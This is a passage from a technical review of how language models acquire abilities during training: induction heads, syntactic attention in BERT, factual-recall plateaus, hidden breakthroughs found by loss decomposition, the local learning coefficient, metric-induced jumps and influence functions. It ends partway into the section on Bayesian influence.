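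Aoyama and colleagues relate this to the critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch hardly improves the direction of each update. With a fixed number of tokens, larger batches also mean fewer updates, and eventually this outweighs the benefit of better updates. Heads can also start forming after fewer updates but later as a share of the run. With 512 sequences per batch, they began to form after about 810 of 1,900 updates (43%), compared with 3,200 of 61,000 (5%) with 16 sequences per batch.

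The V for context length may be partly an artifact of the test. Aoyama and colleagues measured validation loss on 64-token passages so that every model had the same information. A model trained with contexts of 4,096 tokens makes fewer than 2% of its training predictions at the first 64 positions, so it may do worse there even if it is better on long texts.

Batch size and context size influence both when induction heads form and the final loss, so none of this shows that the timing itself affects the final loss. A cleaner test would change when induction heads form while keeping those settings fixed, for example by giving more weight to induction-related data during a chosen part of training.

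## Do grammar and factual recall arrive with the same kind of drop?

Grammar arrives with a steep drop in the total loss in at least one type of transformer. Factual recall instead improves over many steps, after a long plateau in the loss on the facts themselves. In both cases, the model's attention changes before the new ability appears. Interventions on attention during training give the best evidence that this change matters. For grammar, researchers have changed when a structure forms while keeping batch size and context length fixed.

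### Attention that follows sentence structure

*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, by Angelica Chen and colleagues, follows the training of BERT, a masked language model. Masked training hides 15% of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides.

A dependency parse assigns each word in a sentence, except the main one, a parent that it depends on. In "the bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests" and "nests" depends on "builds". Syntactic attention structure is the tendency of individual attention heads to specialise in one such relation, such as linking verbs to their objects.

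For each grammatical relation, Chen and colleagues pick the attention head whose strongest link most often joins a word to its syntactic parent. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words whose parent is found this way. Because the measurement supplies the relation, a high UAS shows that specialised heads exist, but not that the model could parse a sentence by itself.

The grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher log-probability, summed over the tokens with each masked in turn. Guessing would score 50%.

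In every run, the loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. At 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step, this is 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens, but only 0.4 to 0.6 billion predictions. UAS rose sharply at the start of the drop, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply in the second part of the drop, though on some BLiMP sets it fell when the attention structure appeared. Both rises stayed abrupt when continuous measures replaced right-or-wrong scoring.

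### Suppressing and promoting the structure

The order of events suggests that grammar depends on syntactic attention, but a comparison of finished models does not support this. Across 25 BERT models trained from different random seeds, UAS had no significant correlation with BLiMP accuracy or with the loss. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

L = L_masked + λ Σ γ(i, j).

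The sum runs over pairs of words joined by a dependency, and γ is the largest attention weight that any head places between the two words, added over both directions. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. These results are averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. Each model had further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, before being tested on it.

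| Syntactic attention | Masked loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the penalty was on throughout training, neither UAS nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear sudden rise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. This seems too strong, since the penalized model scored 0.67 on BLiMP, which preserves about 70% of the ordinary model's margin over guessing, and they acknowledge that the model eventually represents some of what it lost in other ways. Rewarding the structure did not improve the final BLiMP score, so more syntactic attention does not necessarily improve grammar.

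The penalty may also harm the model by removing local context as well as syntax. Words that depend on each other are often close together, and the penalised model attended less to nearby words in general. Penalising attention between unrelated words at the same distances would show how much of the damage comes from losing local context.

The penalised model's loss also had an early break, at around step 6,000, and for a while it was better than the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an alternative strategy that relies more on the meaning of distant words. When they gave the model excerpts of various lengths with one token masked, it improved first on long excerpts and then on progressively shorter ones. The break falls within the 10,000-step learning-rate warm-up, but the ordinary model had the same warm-up and its break came later, so the schedule alone cannot explain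 the difference.

To find out whether the two strategies compete, they removed the penalty at different times:

- After 3,000 steps, UAS rose earlier and further than in ordinary training.
- Around step 6,000, during the alternative transition, removing the penalty gave the worst final results on every measure of model quality.
- After that transition, the sharp rise in UAS never came back, though the final model was less damaged.

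The simplest explanation is that once a model relies on one strategy for its predictions, the other improves them too little for the model to learn it. The especially bad results around step 6,000 may instead occur because changing the objective during a rapid transition disrupts training.

The evidence that early suppression helps is much weaker. Suppression improved loss by only 0.02 nats, and the 3,000-step duration was chosen because it gave the lowest test loss of the durations tried, which biases the comparison in favour of suppression. The improvement was no longer significant after longer training.

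### What carries over to next-token models

A next-token model predicts each token using only the text before it. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) explains that the model therefore has to build both its predictions and its representation of the sentence incrementally. A masked model can attend from the hidden word "nests" to its parent, "builds". A next-token model has to predict "nests" from the position of "ugly", before "nests" is part of its input. This means attention between a word and its parent can only improve the representation of words the model has already processed.

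The order of events and the effect of the penalty also hold beyond BERT, at least in small models. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, measured UAS in Pythia models and in small GPT-2-style models. A sudden rise in UAS again came before the improvement on BLiMP. Penalising syntactic attention in two-layer models led to very low UAS and lower BLiMP scores. They did not test ending the penalty partway through training, so the competition between strategies and the benefit of brief suppression remain findings about BERT.

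The main question was how well a model's per-token losses predict human reading times. On three of four sets of reading data, the fit peaked near the transition and later got worse, even though the loss kept falling. Models with suppressed syntactic attention tended to fit better at the end of training. Removing single heads from models near the transition gave no significant pattern after correction for multiple tests, so the later decline in fit probably comes from what models learn after the transition rather than from particular heads.

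*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence from a larger trained model, the one-billion-parameter Pythia. Amplifying the output of three attention heads improved or maintained the model's accuracy on sentences with displaced words, such as questions beginning with "what", and improved subject–verb agreement across intervening phrases. This shows that the heads contribute to grammar in the trained model, but not that the model was unable to learn grammar before they formed.

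### Following one grammatical ability through Pythia

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks subject–verb agreement in more detail, in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and in ten runs of the 410-million-parameter one. At steps 256 and 512, the models always favored the singular verb, even with plural subjects. By step 2,000 (about 4 billion tokens), median accuracy across the ten runs of the smaller model was 96.9%.

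The study identifies neurons that process whether the subject is singular or plural, and attention heads that carry this information to the verb's position. This circuit later became sparser while accuracy stayed roughly the same, so stable accuracy doesn't show that the mechanism behind it has stopped changing.

Some of the internal structure also comes before the behaviour. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested what information a model's internal activations contain by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the probe solved agreement tasks almost perfectly at step 512, when the model's own choices were at or below chance. By step 1,000, the model's choices had improved on simple sentences. The model therefore seems to represent the subject's number before it learns to use it in predictions, but the length of the delay is uncertain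 because Pythia has no checkpoints between these two steps. For agreement between a pronoun and its antecedent, the probe and the model improved together.

A separate grammar bump is hard to look for in Pythia's total loss because induction heads appear around step 1,000, between the last checkpoint without agreement and the first at which it was reliably high. Induction and agreement could share a cause or simply develop early at similar speeds. Attention transitions do not always coincide. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared induction with the attention sink, a pattern in which heads concentrate on the first token of a text. In two models trained on the same web corpus, the two changes were 10 to 20 times apart in training tokens, and one was gradual while the other was sharp.

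### The plateau before factual recall

Factual recall is harder to isolate in natural text because a model can often guess an answer from context. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using synthetic biographies. Each person has a unique name and six randomly chosen attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. Every sentence gives the name and the type of attribute before its value, as in "James Frida Zhu's habitation is in Cairo". Each type has 25 sentence templates. For each person, training uses 20 of them and testing uses the other five, so a model cannot succeed by memorising whole sentences.

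If a model knows how common each value is but nothing about individuals, its loss on an attribute with k equally likely values is ln k. With 800 cities, 200 universities, 100 majors, 500 companies and about 74,000 dates, the average over the six attributes is roughly 6.8 nats per attribute.

The main model has 44 million parameters and sees about two million biographies of 64,000 people, or 32 per person. Its loss on the attributes quickly falls to the level of a model that has no knowledge of specific people, stays there, and then declines as the model gradually learns which attributes belong to which person. The plateau's length grows almost in proportion to the number of people. The same three phases appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and in a recurrent network without attention. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*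 (2026) reports a similar plateau when Pythia learns biographies, during which the model gives similar answers about everyone described with the same template.

Earlier research on trained models suggests that recall takes three steps:

1. An early attention layer combines the parts of a name at its last token.
2. The MLPs use the combined name to look up facts about the person.
3. A later attention layer picks out the requested fact where the model has to state it.

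Until the third step works, an error in predicting "Cairo" produces little useful gradient at the name, so the MLPs are slow to learn what to store there. Zucchet and colleagues propose that this causes the plateau.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model from scratch while replacing its attention patterns with those from a checkpoint of a reference model. When the checkpoint came from after the reference model's plateau, the new model had no plateau. Gopalani and Hu also removed a plateau, in a much simpler task, by freezing a trained attention pattern.

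Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. Early in training, the model learns which values are plausible for each type of attribute, so it attends more to the words that indicate the type and less to the name. Attention to the name gradually recovers and increases during the plateau. The early solution moves attention in the wrong direction, much as the unigram rule does in the Markov-chain task of Edelman and colleagues.

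Zucchet and colleagues also consider a statistical explanation, in which the model needs to see several biographies of a person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. They cite the near-proportional growth of the plateau as support. But the model with ready-made attention saw each person just as often and had no plateau, so a lack of data per person cannot be the whole explanation. Slow learning of attention could produce the same growth if the useful part of the gradient shrinks as each person becomes rarer. However, the ready-made attention patterns came from a model trained on the same people, so they might have carried some information about individuals.

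### Fewer people first

How often each person appears in the data affects how long the plateau lasts. Zucchet and colleagues made the i-th person appear with probability proportional to i^(−α), where α = 0 means everyone is equally common. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. At α = 0.7 and 64,000 people, the most common 1% account for about 23% of the biographies. Greater imbalance lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people.

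An uneven distribution becomes a disadvantage later in training, because the model learns rare people slowly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone avoids much of this problem. With 128,000 people, this schedule reached 94.9% accuracy. Training on only 83,000 people throughout gave 97.7% on those people, or 63.3% of the full population, so the schedule's benefit does not come merely from having fewer people to learn. The attention learned on the first group evidently helps the model learn the rest.

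As the model learns about people in the training data, its loss on the attributes of people it has never seen rises above the 6.8-nat baseline. The loss rises because the model starts making confident predictions about unseen people too, although with less confidence than for people in the training data. The best prediction for an unseen person is the overall distribution of values, so favoring some values based on the name can only raise the expected loss. This rise resembles the increase in loss when a model copies in the wrong context.

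### How the three transitions compare

| | Induction heads | Grammar | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on total loss | A small bump | A steep drop in BERT; no separate drop established in next-token models | No drop established in natural text |
| Preceding plateau | In the benefit from distant context | In UAS | In the loss on attributes |
| Structure and behaviour | Appear within the same short window | Syntactic attention, then BLiMP scores | Attention to names, then recall |
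| Causal evidence from training | Altered keys; copyable tokens excluded from the loss | Syntactic attention penalised | Trained attention patterns supplied |

Learning grammar and learning facts affect the total loss differently, largely because syntactic relations can help predict almost any masked word, while a fact about one person matters for very few tokens in ordinary text. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) examines this by inserting biographies of 20,000 people into web text and measuring validation loss on web pages without the biographies. It reports that training with four-bit numbers slows the learning of rare facts, and that this slowdown is not visible in the loss curve.

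Models trained on natural text also do not learn all facts at once. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed recall in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and found that it learned facts about locations faster and more stably than facts involving names. General-purpose attention heads dominated early in training, and some heads that had become inactive took on specialised roles later. Any separate drops in loss would therefore occur at different times and be hard to see in the average.

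The causal experiments support different claims. Smearing keys and supplying attention patterns each made the improvement come earlier, which shows that a missing component had been delaying learning. The grammar penalty shows that removing a structure does damage, which is weaker evidence that its arrival caused the original drop. Rewarding syntactic attention is closer to the first two experiments because it improved the loss early in training, but it also made the final model much worse.

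## Can a circuit form while the total loss hardly moves?

A circuit can form without visibly changing the total loss, because even a sudden improvement on a few tokens can barely change the average. By splitting the loss into smaller pieces and measuring other properties of the network, researchers have found changes that are hard to see in the loss curve, though the evidence comes mainly from very small models. However, some measurements make gradual learning look sudden.

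### How sudden drops add up to a smooth curve

Suppose the tokens in a text fall into four groups, which make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the text. The loss on each group falls from 5 nats to 1 along the same S-shaped curve, but the groups reach the midpoint of that fall at times 0, 2, 4 and 6.

| Time | Group A (40%) | Group B (30%) | Group C (20%) | Group D (10%) | Average loss | Fall since previous row |
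|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.81 | 4.99 | 5.00 | 4.14 | – |
| 1 | 1.73 | 4.27 | 4.96 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 3.00 | 4.81 | 4.99 | 2.84 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 1.73 | 4.27 | 4.96 | 2.29 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 3.00 | 4.81 | 1.84 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.73 | 4.27 | 1.49 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 3.00 | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.73 | 1.08 | 0.16 |

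Each group makes almost two thirds of its progress within two units of time, yet the average falls by a little less in each row than in the one before, as in an ordinary loss curve. An ability that matters for fewer tokens is even harder to see. If the loss on another 1% of the tokens dropped from 5 nats to 1 within a single row, the average would fall by about 0.04 nats more in that row. That is too little to make the drop larger than the previous row's, so the curve would show no bump.

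Wang and colleagues, who fitted S-shaped curves to the losses on single tokens, express the same idea as a formula:

−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ.

Here a is the amount of training, p(τ) is the distribution of the times at which the loss on individual tokens drops, and g is the rate at which the loss falls during a typical drop. If g is similar for all tokens, the shape of the total loss curve depends mostly on how many tokens have their drop at each time. In more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this formula closely matched the measured rate of decline. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later.

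They also changed the training data to give more weight to samples with tokens whose loss tends to drop during a chosen part of training. Validation loss then fell 11% faster than with the original data. This suggests that learning times can help guide the choice of training data, but it doesn't suggest that each drop corresponds to a new circuit.

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) shows how, in a theoretical model, sharp drops in the loss on individual components can add up to a power law in the total loss. An idealised network learns many components independently, and the loss on each one stays nearly constant for a long time and then drops sharply. In one version, the p-th component lowers the loss by 1/p² at a time proportional to p. After the first q drops, the remaining loss is the sum of 1/p² over all later components, which is about 1/q.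 Since q grows in proportion to the training time t, the total loss falls in proportion to 1/t.

A smooth power-law loss curve is not evidence of hidden sudden drops, because it can also arise without any. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes three mechanisms that produce power laws of indistinguishable shape. Averaging exponential declines whose rates follow a gamma distribution produces such a curve, even though none of the declines has a plateau. To find hidden transitions, researchers therefore have to look directly at the parts rather than the total loss.

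### Splitting the loss by direction

Even the loss on a single token can depend on several abilities. To predict a digit in a sum, a model has to add the right pair of digits and carry a 1 when necessary. If it learns these skills at different times, the token's loss curve combines the effects of both.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to separate such skills with a method called POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation). It builds on an earlier method from Lan, Liu and colleagues, in *LCA*, that divides each change in the loss among the individual weights. POLCA divides it among directions in weight space instead, where one direction can involve many weights at once. It has four steps:

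1. At successive checkpoints, find the directions along which the loss surface curves most strongly. These are the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each new direction has to be at right angles to the ones already chosen.
2. For each example and each direction, estimate how much the model's movement along that direction changed the loss on that example between two checkpoints.
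3. Add up these changes over training to get a "projected loss" curve for each example and direction.
4. For each direction separately, group the examples whose projected loss curves have similar shapes.

The estimate in step 2 is

(b · ∇ℓₓ)(b · Δθ) + ½ cₓ (b · Δθ)²,

where b is the direction, ℓₓ is the loss on example x, Δθ is the change in the weights, and cₓ is the curvature of ℓₓ along b. If the slope along b is −2 and the weights move by 0.05, the first term is −0.1 nats. A curvature of 8 adds 0.01, so the estimated change is −0.09. Computing cₓ for every example would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues approximate it from the curvature of the average loss.

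In some directions of high curvature, the weights oscillate without making much lasting progress. The method therefore leaves out directions along which the average projected loss rises over training. Within each remaining direction, it also leaves out examples whose projected loss rises.

To locate a breakthrough in a curve f, Kangaslahti and colleagues look for the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

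A group of examples has a hidden breakthrough if the average of these times comes after the ordinary loss curve has levelled off.

This test has two weaknesses. When the loss is falling, the expression is largest where a drop ends, not where it begins. With successive losses of 2.0, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.1, the expression is −0.6 at the second value, where the drop starts, and +0.6 at the third, where it ends. A drop that begins before the cutoff could therefore count as hidden. More seriously, every curve has a maximum somewhere, so the test does not require the drop to be large, or even larger than the noise.

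### Recovering the skill of carrying

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a transformer with three layers and 9 million parameters that learns to add two three-digit numbers. They computed one new direction every 200 steps, 50 in all, and followed 5,000 output digits. The ordinary loss levelled off around step 1,000.

Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves largely recovered their positions in the answer, because the model learns the thousands, hundreds, tens and units at different times. It did not separate digits that receive a carry from those that don't. With random digits, a carry reaches the tens place 45% of the time and the hundreds place 49.5%. The best group from the ordinary curves contained 51% carries, about the rate expected by chance.

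The projected curves did much better:

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a breakthrough after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| LCA, individual weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA, checkpoints shuffled | 86% | 30.4% |
| POLCA, standard version | 97% | 35.5% |

The comparison with ordinary loss is somewhat unfair, because POLCA produces separate groups for each direction and so has many more chances to find a good group. This task was also used to tune the grouping algorithm and choose the type of direction. The other decompositions are a better comparison, and the standard version of POLCA still outperforms them.

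If random directions can produce a group that is 90% carries, a group that is 97% carries is weak evidence that the network has a special direction for carrying. A likelier explanation is that examples with carries have similar gradients, so their projected curves resemble one another along many directions. The late breakthroughs, by contrast, depend heavily on the choice of directions. They may reflect real changes that random directions miss. But directions with high curvature late in training might also be biased towards late changes, and the test for breakthroughs would count even small ones.

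Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions, but excluded four directions because the average projected loss rose. They labeled the groups by the part of speech of each token and of the three tokens before it. A label counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of a group at one of these positions. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one group with a simple label.

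One group contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its projected loss dropped suddenly while its ordinary loss was falling smoothly. Another direction separated appositives, such as "the capital of France" in "Paris, the capital of France", from similar noun phrases in lists. The projected losses of these two groups moved in opposite directions, although the decreases were generally larger than the increases. Grouping tokens by ordinary loss revealed only one fairly simple skill, continuing nouns that consist of several tokens, and no breakthroughs except very early in training.

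The English results are suggestive but harder to judge, because nobody knows in advance which skills POLCA should find. The paper also doesn't report how often random directions or random groups of tokens get simple labels. After the automatic labelling, the authors chose the final descriptions by reading the ten examples closest to the centre of each group. People are good at finding a common theme in ten examples, so these descriptions need an independent test. One option would be to use the descriptions to predict which new sentences belong to a group before computing their curves.

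POLCA also assumes that a skill develops along a straight line in weight space. If the weights follow a curved path, one transition will be spread over several directions, and one direction may combine several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and suggest that non-orthogonal directions might work better. The most convincing test would be to undo the movement along one direction in the trained model. If that movement produced a skill, the model should lose that skill and keep the others.

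### Measuring how simple a solution is

Splitting the loss cannot reveal a change that doesn't affect the model's predictions, such as two heads coming to compute what four did before. The local learning coefficient (LLC) can respond to such a change because it depends on how many ways there are to alter the weights without raising the loss.

The LLC is defined using the region of weights around a minimum whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and λ is the LLC. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so its length is proportional to ε^(1/2) and the LLC is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, the LLC is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC.

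For an ordinary bowl with d weights, the LLC is d/2, so one can think of it as half the number of weights that matter. It does not depend on steepness, so the losses w² and 100w² have the same LLC. A minimum is called degenerate if its LLC is below d/2.

Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large network. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate the LLC by taking many small, noisy steps from a checkpoint, with a pull that keeps the weights close to where they started. They measure how much higher the loss is, on average, during these steps than at the checkpoint. If many directions are nearly flat, the loss rises little and the estimate is low.

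The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it as data arrives. After n samples, it favours the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n.

L is the loss at the best point of the region and λ is the region's LLC. The loss term grows faster with the amount of data than the λ term, so adding data can shift the preference from a simple but less accurate solution to a more complex, accurate one.

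Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than a simple one, but an LLC 50 higher. The complex solution has the lower free energy once 0.01n is greater than 50 ln n. At n = 10,000 the two sides are 100 and 461, so the simple solution has the lower free energy. At n = 100,000 they are 1,000 and 576, so the complex one does. The two sides are equal near n = 54,500.

The switch is abrupt because the probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F). Around the crossover, the difference in free energy changes by 1 about every 110 samples. The odds therefore go from ten to one in favour of the simple solution to ten to one against it within about 500 samples, less than 1% of the data seen so far. Each solution's loss and LLC stay fixed throughout, and only the relative probability of the two solutions changes.

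### Two stages within the induction bump

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC through the training of a language model with two attention layers, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They divided training at the points where the LLC briefly stopped rising or falling. This gave five stages:

| Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions from word pairs |
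| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences; use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The induction bump consists of two stages, from step 6,500 to step 17,000. In the earlier stage, previous-token heads become clearly visible while the LLC falls. In the later stage, the second-layer heads start to match repeated tokens and the model gets much better at using distant context.

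This is only weak evidence that a circuit can form while the loss hardly moves. The loss fell by 0.18 nats while the previous-token heads developed, the smallest fall in the table, but this took only 2,000 steps. The rate, 0.09 nats per 1,000 steps, is about twice that of the stage in which induction heads form. The loss curve does not show the boundary at step 8,500, or that the network became simpler by this measure before it became more complex again.

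Signs of the circuit appeared even earlier, between steps 900 and 6,500, when the heads that later formed it started to write to and read from the same part of the residual stream. Hoogland and colleagues detected this in the weights before they saw any corresponding change in the heads' attention or in the model's output.

The stages also confirm that previous-token heads can form before induction heads in models trained on text. Muşat and colleagues derived the opposite order for their simplified model.

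The free-energy formula explains some of these stages better than others. It allows a model to move to a solution with a lower loss and a higher LLC, as happened in four of the five stages. But the loss and the LLC both fell while the previous-token heads formed. According to the two terms in the formula, the new solution would have been better for any amount of data, so the formula can't explain why the model took 6,500 steps to start moving towards it. Something else must have caused the delay, such as the path that training takes through weight space. Hoogland and colleagues also say that existing theories do not account for stages in which the LLC falls.

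Their second model changed more clearly while its loss was nearly flat. It has about 50,000 parameters and learns to fit a linear function to examples in its context. Between steps 126,000 and 320,000, its squared-error loss fell by only 0.05, but its LLC fell by 44.1. Over the same steps, many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the internal vectors, shrank to zero, and the model came to read its answer from only a few dimensions of the residual stream. In the previous stage, when the loss fell by only 0.07, its predictions had started to get worse for unusually large inputs while improving for typical ones.

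Several problems limit what one can conclude from the LLC. The theory behind it describes a Bayesian learner, but these networks are trained by following noisy gradients. The LLC is also defined only at a minimum, and most checkpoints are not at one. The estimates are still stable, but Hoogland and colleagues cannot explain why. The stage boundaries depend on how often they saved the model, how much they smoothed the curve and how flat a stretch had to be to count. The first four stages of the language model did recur when they trained with other random seeds.

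The evidence is also correlational. The LLC and the attention heads change at similar times, but nobody has shown that a change in degeneracy causes a circuit to form. Like the loss, the LLC reduces the whole network to one number, so a small circuit in a large model could change it too little to notice. The influence of one training example on another gives more detail and can peak during a transition.

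### Smooth accuracy, changing attention

A model with several attention heads can develop different solutions in parallel, which can also hide transitions. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a small transformer that has to work out which of three tasks it is doing. Each task labels the same 64 classes of items differently. The model sees four labelled items from one task and has to label an item that is not among them, so it cannot copy the answer.

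With one head in each of two layers, the model went through three phases, each of which began with a sudden rise in accuracy and a drop in the loss:

- It first ignored the labelled examples and relied on what it had memorised about the final item. Since each item has a possible label for each of the three tasks, its accuracy levelled off at 30–40%.
- It then looked at the labels in the context, but not at which item each one belonged to. Accuracy rose to about 75%.
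- Finally, the first layer combined each item with its label, and the second layer used these pairs to identify the task. Accuracy reached 100%.

A model can use labels alone to rule out wrong answers. In a simplified version with two tasks, every class has its own label within a task and no class appears twice in the same context. If one of the two possible answers already appears beside another item, it cannot be correct. With K classes and four examples, the model can rule out an answer this way with probability 4/(K − 1). Otherwise it can guess, so its expected accuracy is ½ + 2/(K − 1), or 79% for eight classes. Models restricted to this strategy closely matched the formula.

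With two heads per layer, the steps in the accuracy curve largely disappeared. The workshop version of the paper, *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (2025), reports that one head specialised in the strategy that ignores the context, while the other developed towards the complete solution. Around step 30,000, the second head showed the label-only pattern, and where it attended changed markedly in both layers, but accuracy rose smoothly.

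Minegishi and colleagues suggest that circuits could also form in large language models while the total loss hardly moves, since their loss usually falls smoothly. This is plausible, but their example has only two heads per layer and one kind of task. They also plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, which can make a gradual change look sudden. And a head can show an attention pattern without contributing to the answer. Removing the second head at different points in training would show when the model starts to depend on it.

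### When the metric creates the jump

Some apparent transitions come from the way researchers score a model. Accuracy is the most common cause, because an answer counts as wrong until the right token becomes the most probable one. Suppose three wrong tokens keep probabilities of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.12 while the right one improves steadily:

| Probability of the right token | Loss (nats) | Rank | Accuracy |
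|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1.90 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 1 | 1 |

The loss and the rank of the right answer improve from the start, but accuracy stays at zero and then jumps. Averaging over many questions usually smooths out such jumps, unless the right answers become the most probable ones at about the same time. Rank can also be misleading, because thousands of tokens in a large vocabulary have almost the same tiny probability, so a small increase in the right token's probability can move it up by thousands of places.

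Scores that require a long answer to be entirely correct exaggerate the effect. If a model gets each of ten tokens right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 11% to 35%.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), in response to reports that some abilities appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. They showed that several of these jumps became gradual when measured with a different metric. They compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to one model during training.

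Metrics with a threshold for a correct answer do not explain the abruptness of the transitions with the best evidence. The induction bump appears in the average loss, which has no such threshold, and the grammar transition in BERT stayed abrupt under continuous measures.

Measures of circuits can also create sharp changes. If one of 500 positions has an attention score that is higher by s than the other 499, which all score the same, the softmax gives it a share of e^s/(e^s + 499) of the attention. As s grows steadily from 2 to 4, 6, 8 and 10, this share goes from 1% to 10%, 45%, 86% and 98%. A prefix-matching score can therefore rise in an S-shape even if the attention scores grow at a constant rate.

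In this case, though, the sharpness is at least partly real. Later layers receive the information in proportion to the attention weights, so the head's effect on the rest of the network also changes quickly. An accuracy threshold, by contrast, affects only how the model's outputs are scored. The claim that a circuit formed abruptly is therefore strongest when the circuit's effect on the model's probabilities changes sharply and the change still looks sharp on a linear time axis.

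## How does one training example's effect on another change during a transition?

Influence is the amount by which giving one training example more weight would change the loss on another. During a transition, it can peak or change sign. When it changes sign, an example that used to improve the model's predictions on some text can begin to make them worse. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a small network whose learning follows known equations. There is less evidence from language models, but experiments have shown that changing the weight of repeated text can make induction heads form earlier or later.

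### Influence at a minimum

A single training step on example i changes the loss on example j in proportion to −∇ℓᵢ · ∇ℓⱼ. A classical influence function instead describes how the loss on j would differ if example i had slightly more weight in the training loss and training again ran to a minimum.

Suppose the weights are at a minimum of the total loss, and the weight of example i rises from 1 to 1 + ε. The minimum then moves by an amount Δw that makes the slope zero again:

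H Δw + ε ∇ℓᵢ = 0,

where H is the Hessian of the total loss. Solving for Δw and taking the product with the slope of ℓⱼ gives

influence of i on j = −∇ℓⱼ · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

A negative value means that more weight on i lowers the loss on j, so i helps j.

For a network with one weight, a curvature of 4 and slopes of 2 and 1 for the two examples, the influence is −0.5. If the curvature is 0.001, the influence is −2,000, and if the curvature is zero, the influence is undefined. Large networks have many directions with almost no curvature, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the output.

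At an intermediate checkpoint, the weights are not at a minimum, so the derivation no longer applies. The curvature can also be negative. A curvature of −4 would make the influence +0.5, even though a small training step on example i would still lower the loss on j.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant γ to the curvature in every direction. With a curvature of 0.001, the influence becomes −19.8 for γ = 0.1 and −2.0 for γ = 1. Damping keeps the influence finite, but in flat directions its value depends heavily on γ.

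### Influence as a covariance

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) avoids inverting the Hessian. It replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over nearby weights, in which weights with a lower total loss are more probable. Giving example i more weight makes weights with a high loss on i less probable. If those weights also have a high loss on j, the average loss on j falls. The exact relationship is

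BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ).

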